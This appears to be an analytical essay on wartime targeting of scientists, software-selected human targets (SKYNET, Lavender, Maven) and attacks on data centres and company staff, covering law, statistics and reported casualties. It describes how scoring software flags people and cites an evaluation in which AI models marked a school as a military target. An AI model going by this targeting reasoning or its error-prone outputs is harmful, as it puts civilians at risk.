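A factory can train a new shell-filler in a few weeks, but a weapons programme that loses its chief designer may have nobody to replace him. Governments have therefore sometimes tried to kill an enemy's leading scientists individually. Israel has done this to scientists in Iran's nuclear programme since about 2010, and has widened its choice of targets over time.

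### Iran's nuclear scientists

Between 2010 and 2012, attackers on motorcycles shot Iranian nuclear scientists or fixed magnetic bombs to their cars. Al Majalla's *Can Israel kill Iran's nuclear know-how?* blames Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, and counts five dead, though many accounts name only four. Fereydoun Abbasi-Davani, who later ran Iran's Atomic Energy Organisation, survived one of the bombs. In November 2020, attackers used a satellite-controlled machine gun to kill Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, whom Western and Israeli intelligence regarded as the architect of Iran's nuclear weapons work.

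Fakhrizadeh had led the Amad Plan, a secret programme that officially ended in 2003 or 2004. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War*, Iran then hid the remaining weapons work and moved research it could explain as civilian into universities. Fakhrizadeh also founded SPND, a defence research organisation that Western governments accuse of preserving the skills needed to build a bomb. Iran says its nuclear programme is peaceful.

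On the night of 12 to 13 June 2025, at the start of a twelve-day war, Israel killed nine of Iran's ten most senior nuclear scientists in their homes. It struck them at the same time so that none could warn the others, and killed the tenth a few hours later. Abbasi-Davani was among the dead. Al Majalla reports that Israeli intelligence had chosen the ten by November 2024 and followed their movements for months. The scientists apparently thought they were safe at home because earlier attackers had usually ambushed their victims on the road.

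The Israeli military announced nine deaths the next day (AFP, *Israel says strikes killed 9 Iran nuclear scientists*, 2025) and later listed 11. The Institute for Science and International Security added eight names from Iranian media, making 19, but found no public evidence linking those eight to Amad or SPND. One was an artificial intelligence expert who may have died because Israel bombed the building next door. Another was married to a man on the Israeli list. Shortly before the ceasefire, Israel killed Seyed Mohammad Reza Sedighi Saber in the northern province of Gilan. An Iranian official quoted by Haaretz (2025) said the strike destroyed four homes, killed nine people and injured 33.

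The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. By the time Washington and Tehran announced a deal in June to halt the war (AFP, *The Iranian leaders killed in Israeli-US war*, 2026), Israel had moved on to less senior scientists. *Before winding down the war* (Salem and Shalev, 2026) reports that the first strikes killed SPND's chairman and that a strike in March killed its head of research and eight other people. Mohammad Reza Kia was also killed that month. Little is publicly known about him beyond a few research papers and his years as a doctoral student in nuclear engineering.

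An Israeli security source told the two journalists that the targets included laboratories, libraries, the people who worked in them and "the ranks that could replace them". Nobody has published a reliable total of the scientists killed in 2026. *US-Israeli attacks damage 44 Iranian scientific centers* (2026), from the state broadcaster Press TV, gives an Iranian official's count of the damaged institutions. Press TV has also published profiles of the dead, such as *32-year-old Iranian scientist who was identified by DNA 10 days after martyrdom* (2026), about the missile scientist Mahsa Taheri.

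### What the killings did to the programme

Israel's ambassador to France, Joshua Zarka, said the loss of the whole group in June 2025 had set the programme back by "quite a number of years". Millennium Post's *Israel killed at least 14 scientists in attack on Iran's nuclear know-how* reports his claim and the reply of David Lammy, then Britain's foreign secretary, that strikes could not destroy knowledge Iran had acquired over decades. One Iranian official said hundreds of scientists could replace the dead. The president of Shahid Beheshti University, which had lost five professors, admitted that filling the gap would take time. His statement carries more weight because he had reason to play down the loss.

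Israel's case rests on tacit knowledge, the know-how that engineers gain from experience and cannot fully write down. In 1995 the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that nuclear weapons design depends on it so heavily that the weapons could be "uninvented" if one generation of designers stopped teaching the next. The Institute for Science and International Security adds that Iran's secrecy probably left only a few people who knew how all the parts of a weapon fitted together. Of the eleven scientists on the Israeli list, nine had worked on Amad and six were experts in explosives or in detonating them at many points at once. Four were experts in neutron initiators, which start the chain reaction.

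The eleven were 60 years old on average. No younger colleague could match their experience, but they had also had decades to train successors, and Iran would soon have had to manage without them anyway.

The effect of their deaths is hard to measure because Israel and the United States also bombed nuclear sites in the same war, and Israel destroyed a copy of the programme's archive. The earlier killings were more isolated, and did not stop Iran from later enriching more than 400 kilograms of uranium to as much as 60%, not far below the level used in weapons. But the dead scientists' known expertise was mostly in bomb-making, which requires different skills from enrichment. CSIS's *Disruption or Dismantlement* reports that American officials believed Iran had not resumed building a bomb since 2003, while Israeli officials were increasingly worried that it had. If the Americans were right,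 there was no weapons production at the time for the killings to reduce.

In April 2026 Nicole Grajewski, a nuclear specialist at Sciences Po in Paris, estimated that Iran could still make a gun-type bomb within one to two years if the war stopped and its leaders decided to. A gun-type bomb fires one piece of uranium into another. This design avoids the complicated explosives that several of the dead men specialised in, but it needs more uranium and would be harder to fit on a missile. Al Majalla also describes the damage as a delay of years, and says Iran still has scientists, university departments and contacts in Russia. Both assessments suggest that Israel made it harder for Iran to build a compact warhead but did not remove its ability to build a crude bomb.

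Iran hid many of its surviving nuclear scientists. *Iran nakon izraelskih atentata preostale nuklearne naučnike premjestio na sigurne lokacije*, a summary of Telegraph reporting in the Bosnian newspaper Dnevni avaz, says most of them moved with their families to guarded villas in Tehran or on the northern coast. Israeli experts said that each key scientist had at least one deputy and that Israel had a list of about 100 names. People with no connection to the nuclear programme took over the survivors' university teaching. This may have made the classrooms safer, but scientists in hiding have fewer chances to pass on what they know, so protecting them may cause some of the loss of expertise that Israel wanted.

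Israel also threatened scientists through social media and offered rewards to informers. Iran hanged a nuclear scientist, Rouzbeh Vadi, whom it accused of helping Israel kill his colleagues. The institute expects such fear and suspicion to deter recruits. Danny Citrinowicz, who used to run the Iran branch of Israeli military intelligence, said the deaths had not weakened the remaining scientists' determination to support the regime.

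### The raid on Peenemünde

The RAF tried to kill a group of scientists in their homes on the night of 17 to 18 August 1943. Germany was developing the V-2 rocket at Peenemünde, on the Baltic coast, and the bombers' aiming points included the estate where the engineers and their families lived. The RAF Museum's *Vertical reconnaissance photograph of bomb damage to Peenemunde, August 1943* puts the force at 597 aircraft. They attacked under a full moon, which helped the crews find their targets but also helped German fighters find the bombers. The RAF lost 41 bombers.

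The first target markers fell too far south, around the Trassenheide labour camp, and many crews bombed it. Weapons and Warfare, a military history website, says the camp had no air-raid shelters and that guards kept the workers from leaving. It also says two Polish janitors at the camp had helped bring about the raid by sending maps and sketches of Peenemünde to the Polish resistance. Historians estimate that the raid killed roughly 700 people on the ground, most of them foreign labourers. The Mittelbau-Dora Memorial counts 18 concentration camp prisoners among the dead.

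The bombs wrecked much of the housing estate, but most of the people living there survived. Defense Media Network cites the historians Frederick Ordway and Mitchell Sharpe, who called the residents' survival perhaps the raid's greatest failure. Only two important staff members died, including Walter Thiel, who had led the development of the rocket's engine. Wernher von Braun, who led the project, survived. The raid delayed rocket production by about six weeks, and the Germans moved it to the underground Mittelwerk.

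In 1943 the RAF lost about 20 aircraft for each important German specialist it killed. In 2025 Israel killed ten Iranian specialists within hours, because it knew their addresses and had weapons accurate enough to hit them. The Israeli strikes still killed relatives and neighbours. Germany and Iran both responded by dispersing and hiding what was left.

### Losing scientists and losing buildings

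*Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) compares the damage that losing people and losing buildings did to German and Austrian science. It follows university departments of physics, chemistry and mathematics from the 1920s to 1980 and measures their output by their scientists' publications and citations. After 1933 the Nazi government dismissed Jewish and politically suspect scientists, removing more than half the staff of some departments and nobody from others. Allied bombs later destroyed some university buildings and missed others.

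Successful departments attract both talented people and money for buildings, so comparing good departments with bad ones would not separate the effects of the two. The dismissals and the bombing avoid much of this problem, because officials dismissed people for their ancestry or politics, and bomber crews targeted cities without regard to the quality of their chemistry departments. Changes in output after each event therefore probably reflect the loss of staff or buildings.

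Waldinger reports the losses in standard deviations, a measure of how widely departments' output usually varied.

| Loss | Fall in output at first | In the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of a department's human capital (its scientists) | 0.2 standard deviations | The fall persisted |
| 10% of its physical capital (its buildings) | 0.05 standard deviations | The fall did not persist |

Losing scientists did about four times as much damage at first as losing buildings, and departments recovered only from the loss of buildings. Dismissing star scientists did much more damage than average, because they attract other successful scientists. The loss of five professors at Shahid Beheshti University could therefore affect for years who wants to study or teach there.

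The comparison with Iran is loose. Most of the dismissed Germans were still alive, and some went on to work for Germany's enemies. Waldinger also measured published research, which depends on attracting talented people to a department over many years. A weapons programme needs only one working design, and a government can order people to work on it.

Equipment may also matter more in a weapons programme than buildings did in a university. *What Do Lab Disasters Tell Us about the Importance of Physical Capital* (Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, 2021) describes research on laboratories hit by fires, floods and explosions, in which scientists who lost specialised equipment produced substantially less for a long time. Centrifuges and explosives test chambers are specialised equipment too, so bombing them could also do lasting harm.

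### Whether being critical makes a scientist a target

The killings of 2010 to 2012 and of 2020 took place when few lawyers would have said that Israel and Iran were at war. Outside an armed conflict, human rights law forbids almost all deliberate killing. In the wars of 2025 and 2026, a civilian scientist's protection depended on whether weapons research counted as direct participation in hostilities. Under the ICRC's 2009 test, it does not count.

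Michael Schmitt, a law professor at West Point who attended the ICRC's expert meetings, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Scientists and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2025) for a wider test, based on how critical a person's work is to using force against the enemy. Under this test, a civilian with an indispensable role is taking a direct part in hostilities, even if someone else will fire the weapon. Schmitt thinks a nuclear weapon would restrict an enemy's choices as soon as a state possessed it, so a scientist knowingly helping to build one could be a lawful target. General research that turns out to be useful would not be enough. He leaned towards considering the June 2025 strikes lawful, but said he did not have enough facts to be sure.

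Schmitt compares Iranian nuclear scientists to the people who made roadside bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan. Experts with military experience thought that soldiers could attack the bomb makers even away from their workshops, partly because the bombs would soon explode nearby. That reason does not apply well to Iran, which had no nuclear weapon and, according to American intelligence, was not building one.

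Most lawyers reject Schmitt's wider test, according to Völkerrechtsblog's *Who Are Legitimate Targets in Modern Armed Conflicts?* (2026). They think scientists who are not part of a specific military operation only build up their side's capacity to fight. Völkerrechtsblog's *Beyond the Reactor* contrasts this with an American position that leading weapons scientists are "quasi-combatants". The Iranian scholar Zarneshan, in *ترور هدفمند دانشمندان هسته‌ای در حملة اسرائیل علیه ایران* ("Targeted Killing of Nuclear Scientists in Israel's Attack on Iran"), calls Israel's justification an expansive and one-sided reading of the law.

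Under the majority view, a driver taking shells to guns at the front loses his protection even though any other driver could do the job, while the only physicist who can make a bomb work keeps his. This result is odd, but an enemy can see where the truck is going, whereas it can usually judge a physicist's importance only from secret intelligence, which outsiders cannot check. Nils Melzer, who wrote the ICRC's guidance, warned that attackers could apply a test of indispensability to suit themselves.

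Under Schmitt's test, "the ranks that could replace them" would remain protected, because a student who might one day join a weapons programme has no role in it yet. It is less clear whom the test protects within the programme. If every key scientist has a deputy, no individual is indispensable and the test might protect them all. If the attacker applies the test to the team instead, everyone in it may be a target. Each successful attack can also justify the next, because killing the chief makes the deputy more important.

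W. Hays Parks suggested a broader rule of thumb in 1989. A civilian was more likely to be a lawful target if the state had exempted him from military service because his civilian job contributed more to the war effort. Parks's main example was a key scientist in a vital weapons programme. But Ukraine exempts drone makers' staff for the same reason, and in the Second World War Britain's list of reserved occupations included miners, farm workers and railwaymen.

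Schmitt also wrote in 2005 that doubtful cases should usually count as direct participation, because this gives civilians a reason to stay away from the fighting. A scientist whom a government forces to work on a weapon cannot choose to stay away, but Schmitt accepts that this scientist is a direct participant too.

A 2026 Völkerrechtsblog article by Feyza Gül Keskin Kalyon considers employees of Palantir, an American company whose software helps the US military identify targets. She argues that general software engineers keep their protection, but that people who operate the system to supply intelligence for a particular operation lose it while they do so. She then suggests that the whole American targeting campaign against Iran could count as one operation, even if an engineer does not know which strikes will follow. Defining an operation that broadly would also widen the majority's rule,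 because the rule exposes more people when an operation is larger.

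## Choosing human targets by algorithm: Lavender and its predecessors

Israeli intelligence officers followed Iran's ten leading nuclear scientists for months before the strikes of June 2025. No army has enough analysts to follow tens of thousands of people that way, so some have used software to search phone records and other data for people who resemble known members of an enemy organisation. The best-known systems are SKYNET, an American analysis of Pakistani phone records, and Lavender, which Israel used to mark suspected militants in Gaza. In the 2026 war with Iran, American forces used Maven, which handles information about places as well as people, to plan strikes.

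### How software scores people

Suppose an intelligence agency has identified 500 members of an armed group in a territory of a million people and wants to find the rest. It gives the software the records of the 500, labelled as members, and those of several thousand other residents, labelled as non-members. Some of those residents will be undiscovered members, so a few of the labels are wrong.

The software then looks for features that differ between the two sets of records, such as how often someone phones known members, how often he changes his phone, or which messaging groups he has joined. It gives more weight to the features that separate the two sets best, and uses those weights to score everyone in the territory, say from 1 to 100. The score measures how much a person resembles the 500, so a mechanic who repairs the group's trucks may score highly because he talks to its members every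 day, even if he doesn't fight.

Finally, someone chooses a threshold, and the agency treats everyone who scores above it as a suspected member. A lower threshold flags more members but also more non-members. The right level depends on how many mistakes the agency will accept. A commander who is running out of targets has a reason to lower it.

### SKYNET and signature strikes

In 2015 The Intercept published slides, leaked by Edward Snowden, about SKYNET, a US National Security Agency (NSA) program that looked for al-Qaeda couriers among about 55 million Pakistani phone users. Its software used some 80 features, including users' journeys, changes of SIM card and a habit of receiving calls but never making them. Grothoff and Porup (2016), in Ars Technica's *The NSA's SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people*, explain that the NSA had only seven known couriers. It trained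 the software on six of them and a large random sample of other users, then tested whether the software could find the seventh.

At a threshold that caught half of the couriers, the software wrongly flagged 0.18% of other people, and an improved version reduced this to 0.008%. Those rates amount to 99,000 and 4,400 people in a population of 55 million. If Pakistan had 1,000 couriers, the improved version would have flagged 500 of them and 4,400 other people, so about nine in ten people on the list would have been innocent. Patrick Ball, a statistician who has testified at war crimes trials, told Ars Technica that seven couriers were too few to train and test such a system, and that the NSA's error rates were too optimistic.

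Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, had one of the highest scores. He had interviewed Osama bin Laden but denied belonging to al-Qaeda. His work took him to many of the places a courier would visit, and the phone records could not show why he went.

The Ars Technica headline overstated the evidence. Martin Robbins pointed out in the Guardian that the slides describe a search for couriers, who are most useful alive because they lead to commanders. Nobody has shown that the United States killed anyone because of a SKYNET score alone. But Michael Hayden, a former head of both the NSA and the CIA, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata", meaning records of who contacts whom, when and from where.

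The CIA also attacked people in Pakistan without knowing their names, because their behaviour looked like that of militants. Officials called these signature strikes. In March 2011 drones killed about 40 people at a gathering in Datta Khel, in the north-west. Residents said that elders had met to settle a dispute over a chromite mine, while American officials insisted that the dead were militants. The New York Times reported in 2012 that the Obama administration counted all men of military age in a strike zone as combatants unless later intelligence proved them innocent, a method that would rarely reveal a mistake.

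### What +972 Magazine reported about Lavender

*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call, gave the first detailed account of the Israeli system. Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza, each identified only by an initial (+972 Magazine, 2024). The officers said that early in the war Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, most of them junior.

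According to the officers, the army checked a sample of several hundred names, found that the system was right about 90% of the time, and then approved wide use of its lists. One officer said he spent about "20 seconds" on each person before authorising a bombing, mostly to make sure that the target was a man (Longreads, 2024). The army assumed that Hamas had no women in its fighting units, so it treated a woman's name as a software error. This check could not detect when the software had confused a man with a militant of the same name.

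Another program, Where's Daddy?, alerted the army when a marked man went home, often to his family, as The Conversation reports. The officers said people were easier to find at home than in a military building. In the first weeks, commanders could accept the deaths of 15 to 20 civilians for each junior militant, and several times they approved strikes that they expected to kill more than 100 civilians along with a senior commander. One officer told the Guardian that the army used cheap unguided bombs on junior men because it did not want to waste expensive ones, according to SiliconANGLE (2024).

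If these accounts are accurate, the limit on civilian deaths put more civilians at risk than the software's errors did. In 100 strikes on junior militants, a 10% error rate would mean that ten of the intended targets were civilians, while the limit would have allowed the army to kill up to 2,000 bystanders. Many strikes would have killed far fewer people than the limit allowed, but even an average of one bystander per strike would mean 100 civilian deaths, ten times as many as from the errors.

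### What the Israeli military denies

The Israeli military (IDF) says it does not use artificial intelligence to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It calls Lavender "simply a database" that combines intelligence from different sources, and says its rules require analysts to check independently that each target is lawful. IDF spokesman Nadav Shoshani defended the use of Lavender a few days after the article appeared, UPI (2024) reported. Both sides therefore agree that Lavender exists, that it contains information about suspected militants, and that analysts consult it when choosing targets.

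In *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing*, the IDF also denies that Lavender or Habsora, a system that suggests buildings to bomb, selects targets autonomously. But the officers said that people approved Lavender's suggestions with hardly any checking, not that it launched attacks by itself. A rule requiring careful checks does not show that officers followed it, since they could still spend only 20 seconds on each name. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) adds that the military does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a larger scale.

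The denial about artificial intelligence is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University. An officer from Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, whom the organisers introduced as Colonel Yoav, said his team had used machine learning to find Hamas missile commanders during the fighting of 2021. The software ranked people by how closely they resembled known members. He said people still made the final decisions. The lecture is on-the-record evidence that Israel had such a method, but not that it used the method in the same way after October 2023.

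The features that reporters often attribute to Lavender, such as changing phones every few months or sharing a WhatsApp group with a militant, come from *The Human-Machine Team*, a book published in 2021 under a pen name. Abraham identified its author as the commander of Unit 8200. The book describes how to build such a system, so Lavender may or may not use the same features.

The 37,000 figure, the error rate, the 20 seconds and the limits on civilian deaths all came from the six officers. Fortune (2024) noted that +972 had shared their accounts with the Guardian, so the Guardian's article was not independent confirmation. A New York Times investigation in December 2024 gave stronger evidence for the limits. It drew on military records and interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, and found that an order of 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives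 in a strike. The military acknowledged it had changed its rules after the Hamas attack that day, but said they remained lawful.

In 2025 the Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported on a classified Israeli database that listed about 8,900 fighters as dead or probably dead by May of that year. Gaza's health ministry had by then counted about 53,000 deaths, so the listed fighters made up about one in six of those deaths. The military said the figures were wrong. The database probably undercounts dead fighters, since Israel could not name all of them. The comparison also covers the whole war, so it cannot show how many people died because Lavender had marked them.

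A United Nations committee on Israeli practices in the occupied territories concluded in November 2024 that Israel's use of AI-assisted targeting with little human oversight, combined with heavy bombs, showed disregard for its duty to distinguish civilians from combatants. The committee could not inspect Lavender because Israel does not cooperate with the committee. The International Criminal Court's public summary of its warrants for Netanyahu and Gallant does not mention Lavender.

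### How many of the people flagged are civilians

Whether a list contains mostly fighters depends on the software's error rates and on how rare fighters are. Suppose that, in a territory of one million people, 2% of whom are fighters, the software flags 90% of the fighters and only 1% of everyone else. The 2% share is close to the proportion in Gaza, where the leaked database listed more than 47,000 active fighters in a population of over two million.

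If software screens one million people, 20,000 of them fighters, and correctly flags 90% of the fighters but wrongly flags 1% of the civilians, its list will contain 18,000 fighters and 9,800 civilians. Civilians will make up about 35% of the list, despite the low error rate, because they far outnumber fighters in the population. If the software wrongly flagged 5% of civilians, the list would contain 49,000 of them, or nearly three for every fighter.

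A claim that a system is "90% accurate" can therefore mean different things. If it means that 10% of the names on the list are wrong, a list of 37,000 contains 3,700 mistakes. If it means that the software wrongly flags 10% of all civilians, then in the example above it would flag 98,000 civilians and 18,000 fighters. The check Abraham described covered people Lavender had already marked, so the first meaning fits better. To keep errors to 10% of the list, the software in the example would have to flag only about one civilian in 500.

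The result also depends on how the system's builders defined a member. One of Abraham's sources said that Lavender's training data included employees of Gaza's Hamas-run internal security ministry, whom he did not consider militants, and civil defence workers, who rescue people from collapsed buildings. Software trained on such examples will search for similar people, even if nobody has decided to attack rescue workers.

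Suppose the territory also has 60,000 people who work for the armed group's civil administration, and another 200,000 who support the group but do not work for it. The software still flags 90% of the people who fit the definition it learned and 1% of those who do not.

| Definition of a member | People flagged | Share who fit the definition | Share who are fighters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters only | 27,800 | 65% | 65% |
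| Fighters and employees | 81,200 | 89% | 22% |
| Fighters, employees and supporters | 259,200 | 97% | 7% |

By the widest definition, the software makes almost no errors, but 93% of the people on its list are not fighters. An officer who checked a sample against that definition would conclude that the system worked very well. Under the ICRC's 2009 test, clerks and supporters who take no direct part in the fighting remain civilians, so it would be unlawful to kill them even if the list identified them accurately.

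### Maven and the school in Minab

Palantir's Maven Smart System combines more than 150 data sources so that military staff can find, review and assign targets in one program. Officials involved in a Pentagon inquiry said it cut the time needed to prepare target lists from hours to minutes before the attack on Iran, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

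One of them was an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. On 28 February 2026 two Tomahawk missiles killed more than 150 people there, including at least 123 children. The school stood on land that had belonged to a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and American records still classified it as part of the base. Commercial satellite images show that the school was walled off from the base by 2017, and that by 2018 it had brightly painted walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noted changes to the site in 2019, but in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database.

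The mistake at Minab came from a wrong label, not from scoring people. The site already had that label when staff entered it into Maven, and it came out as a recommended target for the first day. The officials said that some staff at US Central Command had expected the software to catch outdated information. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. According to a person familiar with the work, the company has since added a function that checks the intelligence behind each target for inconsistencies.

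The officials also blamed the rush to finish the target list and cuts to the teams that try to prevent civilian deaths. Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from it reviewed the site. A review might also have missed the school, but when a few people use software to process a thousand targets, they have less time to check each one for details such as a playground.

Software working alone might have mistaken the school for a military target even with current photographs. Vals, an AI evaluation company, gave commercial models satellite images of the site from 2024 and 2025 and asked them to mark military targets. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school in 69% of trials, more often than any other model, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target*. The tests do not show that any of these models played a part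 in the strike, and asking for targets may have made the models more likely to mark some. Anthropic said that such uses break its rules and that current AI systems are not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons.

The fullest official findings come from a United Nations fact-finding mission, which reported in September 2026. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. The mission concluded that American forces had known of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and had acted recklessly, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. The US Defense Department declined to comment on the report, according to the Los Angeles Times.

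The published accounts do not fully agree on how the mistake happened. The UN mission says the United States relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, while the Pentagon officials emphasise the old classification. According to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, The New York Times found that planners had used images about seven years old that did not show the school. But images of that age should have shown the walls and the pitch, which were there by 2018.

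The Pentagon's own report could resolve some of this, but in mid-October it was still unpublished. Officials who asked not to be named told reporters that it had been almost complete for months, while a Pentagon spokesperson said that the investigation was continuing. Hegseth's advisers planned to hold the report back until after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it, so the Pentagon could postpone the deadline by keeping the investigation open.

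## Attacks on data centres and arms workers, 2024 to 2026

Armed forces prepare target lists with software that runs in data centres, many of them owned by companies that also serve banks, shops and television channels. On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones struck data centres of Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, in the Persian Gulf region. That autumn Russia and Ukraine attacked each other's data centres. Iran also threatened the employees of American technology companies. Ukrainian drones killed warehouse workers in Russia and injured people living beside a drone factory.

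### Amazon's data centres in the Gulf

Shahed drones hit two AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and started fires. A third, in Bahrain, was also damaged, possibly by a drone that landed nearby. According to Amazon's account in The Intercept, the strikes damaged the buildings and their power supply, and water used to fight the fires caused more damage. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* reports that people in the UAE lost access to banking and food-delivery apps, and that AWS had not restored normal service 11 days later. According to Mint, the company said in September that it could not recover data held only at two of the sites, though most customers had restarted elsewhere from backups.

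The Iranian strikes were the first documented deliberate attack on commercial data centres in a military operation, according to *Clouds of war* (2026), an analysis by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research. Iranian state television said that the Revolutionary Guard had launched the strikes to identify the centres' role in the enemy's military and intelligence work. Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt, writing in Just Security, object that an attacker must establish a target's military role before attacking, and that in doubtful cases the law presumes a building to be civilian. They think Iran more likely suspected military use without being sure of it.

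Nobody has shown publicly that American forces used these sites. The Pentagon normally requires cloud companies to keep its data in the United States or on its own premises, so Klonowska and Schmitt doubt that it stored much in the Gulf. They find it more plausible that a military would run AI software there, because forces in combat need quick answers and signals take longer to reach a distant computer. Amazon is one of four companies with a large Pentagon cloud contract, but that contract does not make all its buildings targets.

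If the military did use the sites, the two lawyers think that destroying one of several copies of its data would still bring a small advantage. An attacker would have to weigh that gain against the harm to civilians. Civilians would probably suffer more than the military, since an army is more likely to keep spare copies than a small firm that rents one server. Lawyers disagree about how to count this harm. The United States and Israel treat a building that cannot be attacked in parts as a single military objective, so they do not count the civilian servers inside it, but the ICRC does.

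A data centre's status as a military target can also change with the work its computers are doing. Anthropic, an American AI company, trained its Claude model partly on 500,000 chips at an Amazon site in Indiana, and American forces reportedly used Claude in the war with Iran. Ioannis Kalpouzos, an international lawyer at Harvard, told The Intercept that the site could become a target while it was adapting the model for military operations. Having trained the model earlier would not be enough to make it one. An enemy would struggle to find out what work the site was doing, since even cloud companies do not always know what their customers are doing.

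### Iran's list of companies

On 11 March the Iranian news agency Tasnim listed dozens of sites in the region as enemy technology infrastructure, including data centres belonging to Microsoft and Google. On 31 March the Revolutionary Guard declared 18 American companies "legitimate targets", among them Palantir, Intel, Tesla, Microsoft and Google, and accused them of helping to design and track assassinations. It advised their employees to evacuate immediately and told everyone living within a kilometre to seek safety.

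The law of war requires an attacker to warn civilians of attacks that may affect them, unless circumstances do not permit it. But a warning does not make an office a lawful target, and civilians who ignore it keep their protection. Customary law also forbids threats whose main purpose is to spread terror among civilians. If the Guard mainly wanted to frighten staff into staying at home, it was applying Trenchard's idea about munitions workers without first attacking their workplace.

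A list of companies also makes no distinction between buildings and people, although the law has separate tests for them. Feyza Gül Keskin Kalyon considers the people in an article on Palantir for Völkerrechtsblog. She chose the company because much is publicly known about its work for the American military. Palantir sends civilian engineers to work beside its customers and adapt its software to their operations. Besides Maven, it makes Gotham, which can direct drones and satellites to gather information. Palantir says soldiers still choose and approve the targets.

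Keskin Kalyon applies the ICRC's 2009 test of direct participation in hostilities. Helping to find targets for air strikes easily reaches the threshold of harm. The direct causation requirement separates the software's operators from its developers, since the ICRC's examples include identifying targets and passing analysed intelligence to attacking forces. The belligerent nexus requirement depends on the purpose of each person's act, so a company's contracts or its chief executive's speeches cannot determine whether all its staff meet it.

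| Employee's work | Protection from direct attack | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Using Maven to supply intelligence for a particular attack | Lost while doing the work | The work is part of a specific operation |
| Operating Maven or Gotham for the campaign against Iran, without knowing which strikes will follow | Possibly lost while doing the work | Depends on whether a whole campaign counts as one operation |
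| Developing general AI software | Kept | The work only adds to military capacity |
| Maintaining software for civilian health services | Kept | The work has no connection to the fighting |
| Human resources | Kept | The work is too remote from any attack |

The second row is the most doubtful. Keskin Kalyon relies on Nils Melzer's argument that someone who trains fighters for a planned attack can be taking a direct part in it even without knowing when or where it will happen. But the trainer in Melzer's argument prepares people for one attack, and the American campaign consisted of many. An engineer who keeps Maven running throughout such a campaign is arguably closer to a worker who supplies shells to every gun on the front.

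Even the engineer in the first row would regain protection from attack after stopping that work. Critics call this a revolving door, because a person could help plan strikes by day and be safe at home. An enemy would also struggle to tell which engineers are in the first row. They may share an office with hundreds of others, whose likely deaths would count against an attack. Keskin Kalyon analyses only employees in countries at war. An attack on staff in a neutral country would also raise the question of whether the attacker may use force there at all.

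UNIDIR does not say whether helping to run a data centre used by both soldiers and civilians could amount to direct participation, only that the question is becoming more important. Keskin Kalyon's reasoning suggests that a technician who replaces a cooling pump or a failed server would normally stay protected, because the repair keeps the whole building running and is not part of an attack. The Tallinn Manual 2.0, a 2017 guide to the law on cyber operations, takes the same view of general computer maintenance, even if someone later uses the computers in the fighting.

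UNIDIR expects the risk to grow if armies bring civilian engineers close to the front to maintain equipment. It advises technology companies that supply armed forces to assess the danger to their sites, as arms manufacturers already do. It also asks whether governments should have to keep military computing in separate buildings. The United States already does this for some of its data, and Microsoft runs data centres in Iowa and Virginia exclusively for the Pentagon. Separation would protect ordinary customers, but technicians at the military sites would be working inside a much clearer target.

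### Whether a company can be a target

Ukraine began a campaign against the Russian retailer Wildberries in July 2026 with a drone attack that killed eight employees. By late August, it had struck more than 20 of the company's warehouses, according to the Lieber Institute's *Wildberries and the Unit of Analysis in Targeting Law* (2026). Five more people died in the Moscow region on 4 August, one in Voronezh a week later and another near Moscow on 16 August, bringing the death toll to at least 15. The German broadcaster Deutsche Welle estimated that Wildberries had lost between 17% and 22% of its storage space by 5 August. On 7 August, a drone hit its warehouse in Yekaterinburg, about 1,700 kilometres from the border.

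Many of the goods belonged to small businesses that sell through the website. Analysts put their losses at 215 to 280 billion roubles. Wildberries refused to compensate them, because a few weeks earlier it had changed its contracts to exclude damage from drones.

President Zelensky first justified the strikes by pointing to what particular warehouses were supplying, but he also called them "long-range sanctions". By late July he was arguing that the company enabled the sale of military goods. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, spoke of ending Russians' illusion that they lived in peacetime. Ukrainian analysts said the strikes would also reduce the taxes that pay for the war.

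Davit Khachatryan, the international lawyer who wrote the Lieber Institute's article, thinks Ukraine confused the rules for sanctions with the rules for bombing. A government can sanction a company, as Poland did to Wildberries in 2022, calling it Russia's largest taxpayer. But an attacker may only target objects that meet the definition of a military objective. Radars and missile launchers can sometimes count together as a military objective because they work as one air defence system. The roughly 200 large Wildberries sites share an owner but have no shared military function, so if one site passes drone parts to the army, an attacker learns little about the others.

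Khachatryan also cites a cyber operation of 10 and 11 August, in which Ukrainian military intelligence disrupted the company's payments and customer service. The operation was probably too minor to count as an attack in law. But payment systems have nothing to do with drone parts, so he takes it as a sign that Ukraine was targeting the business itself. The inference is reasonable, but it does not make every strike unlawful. If a warehouse was supplying the army, Ukraine could lawfully attack it even while hoping to damage the company.

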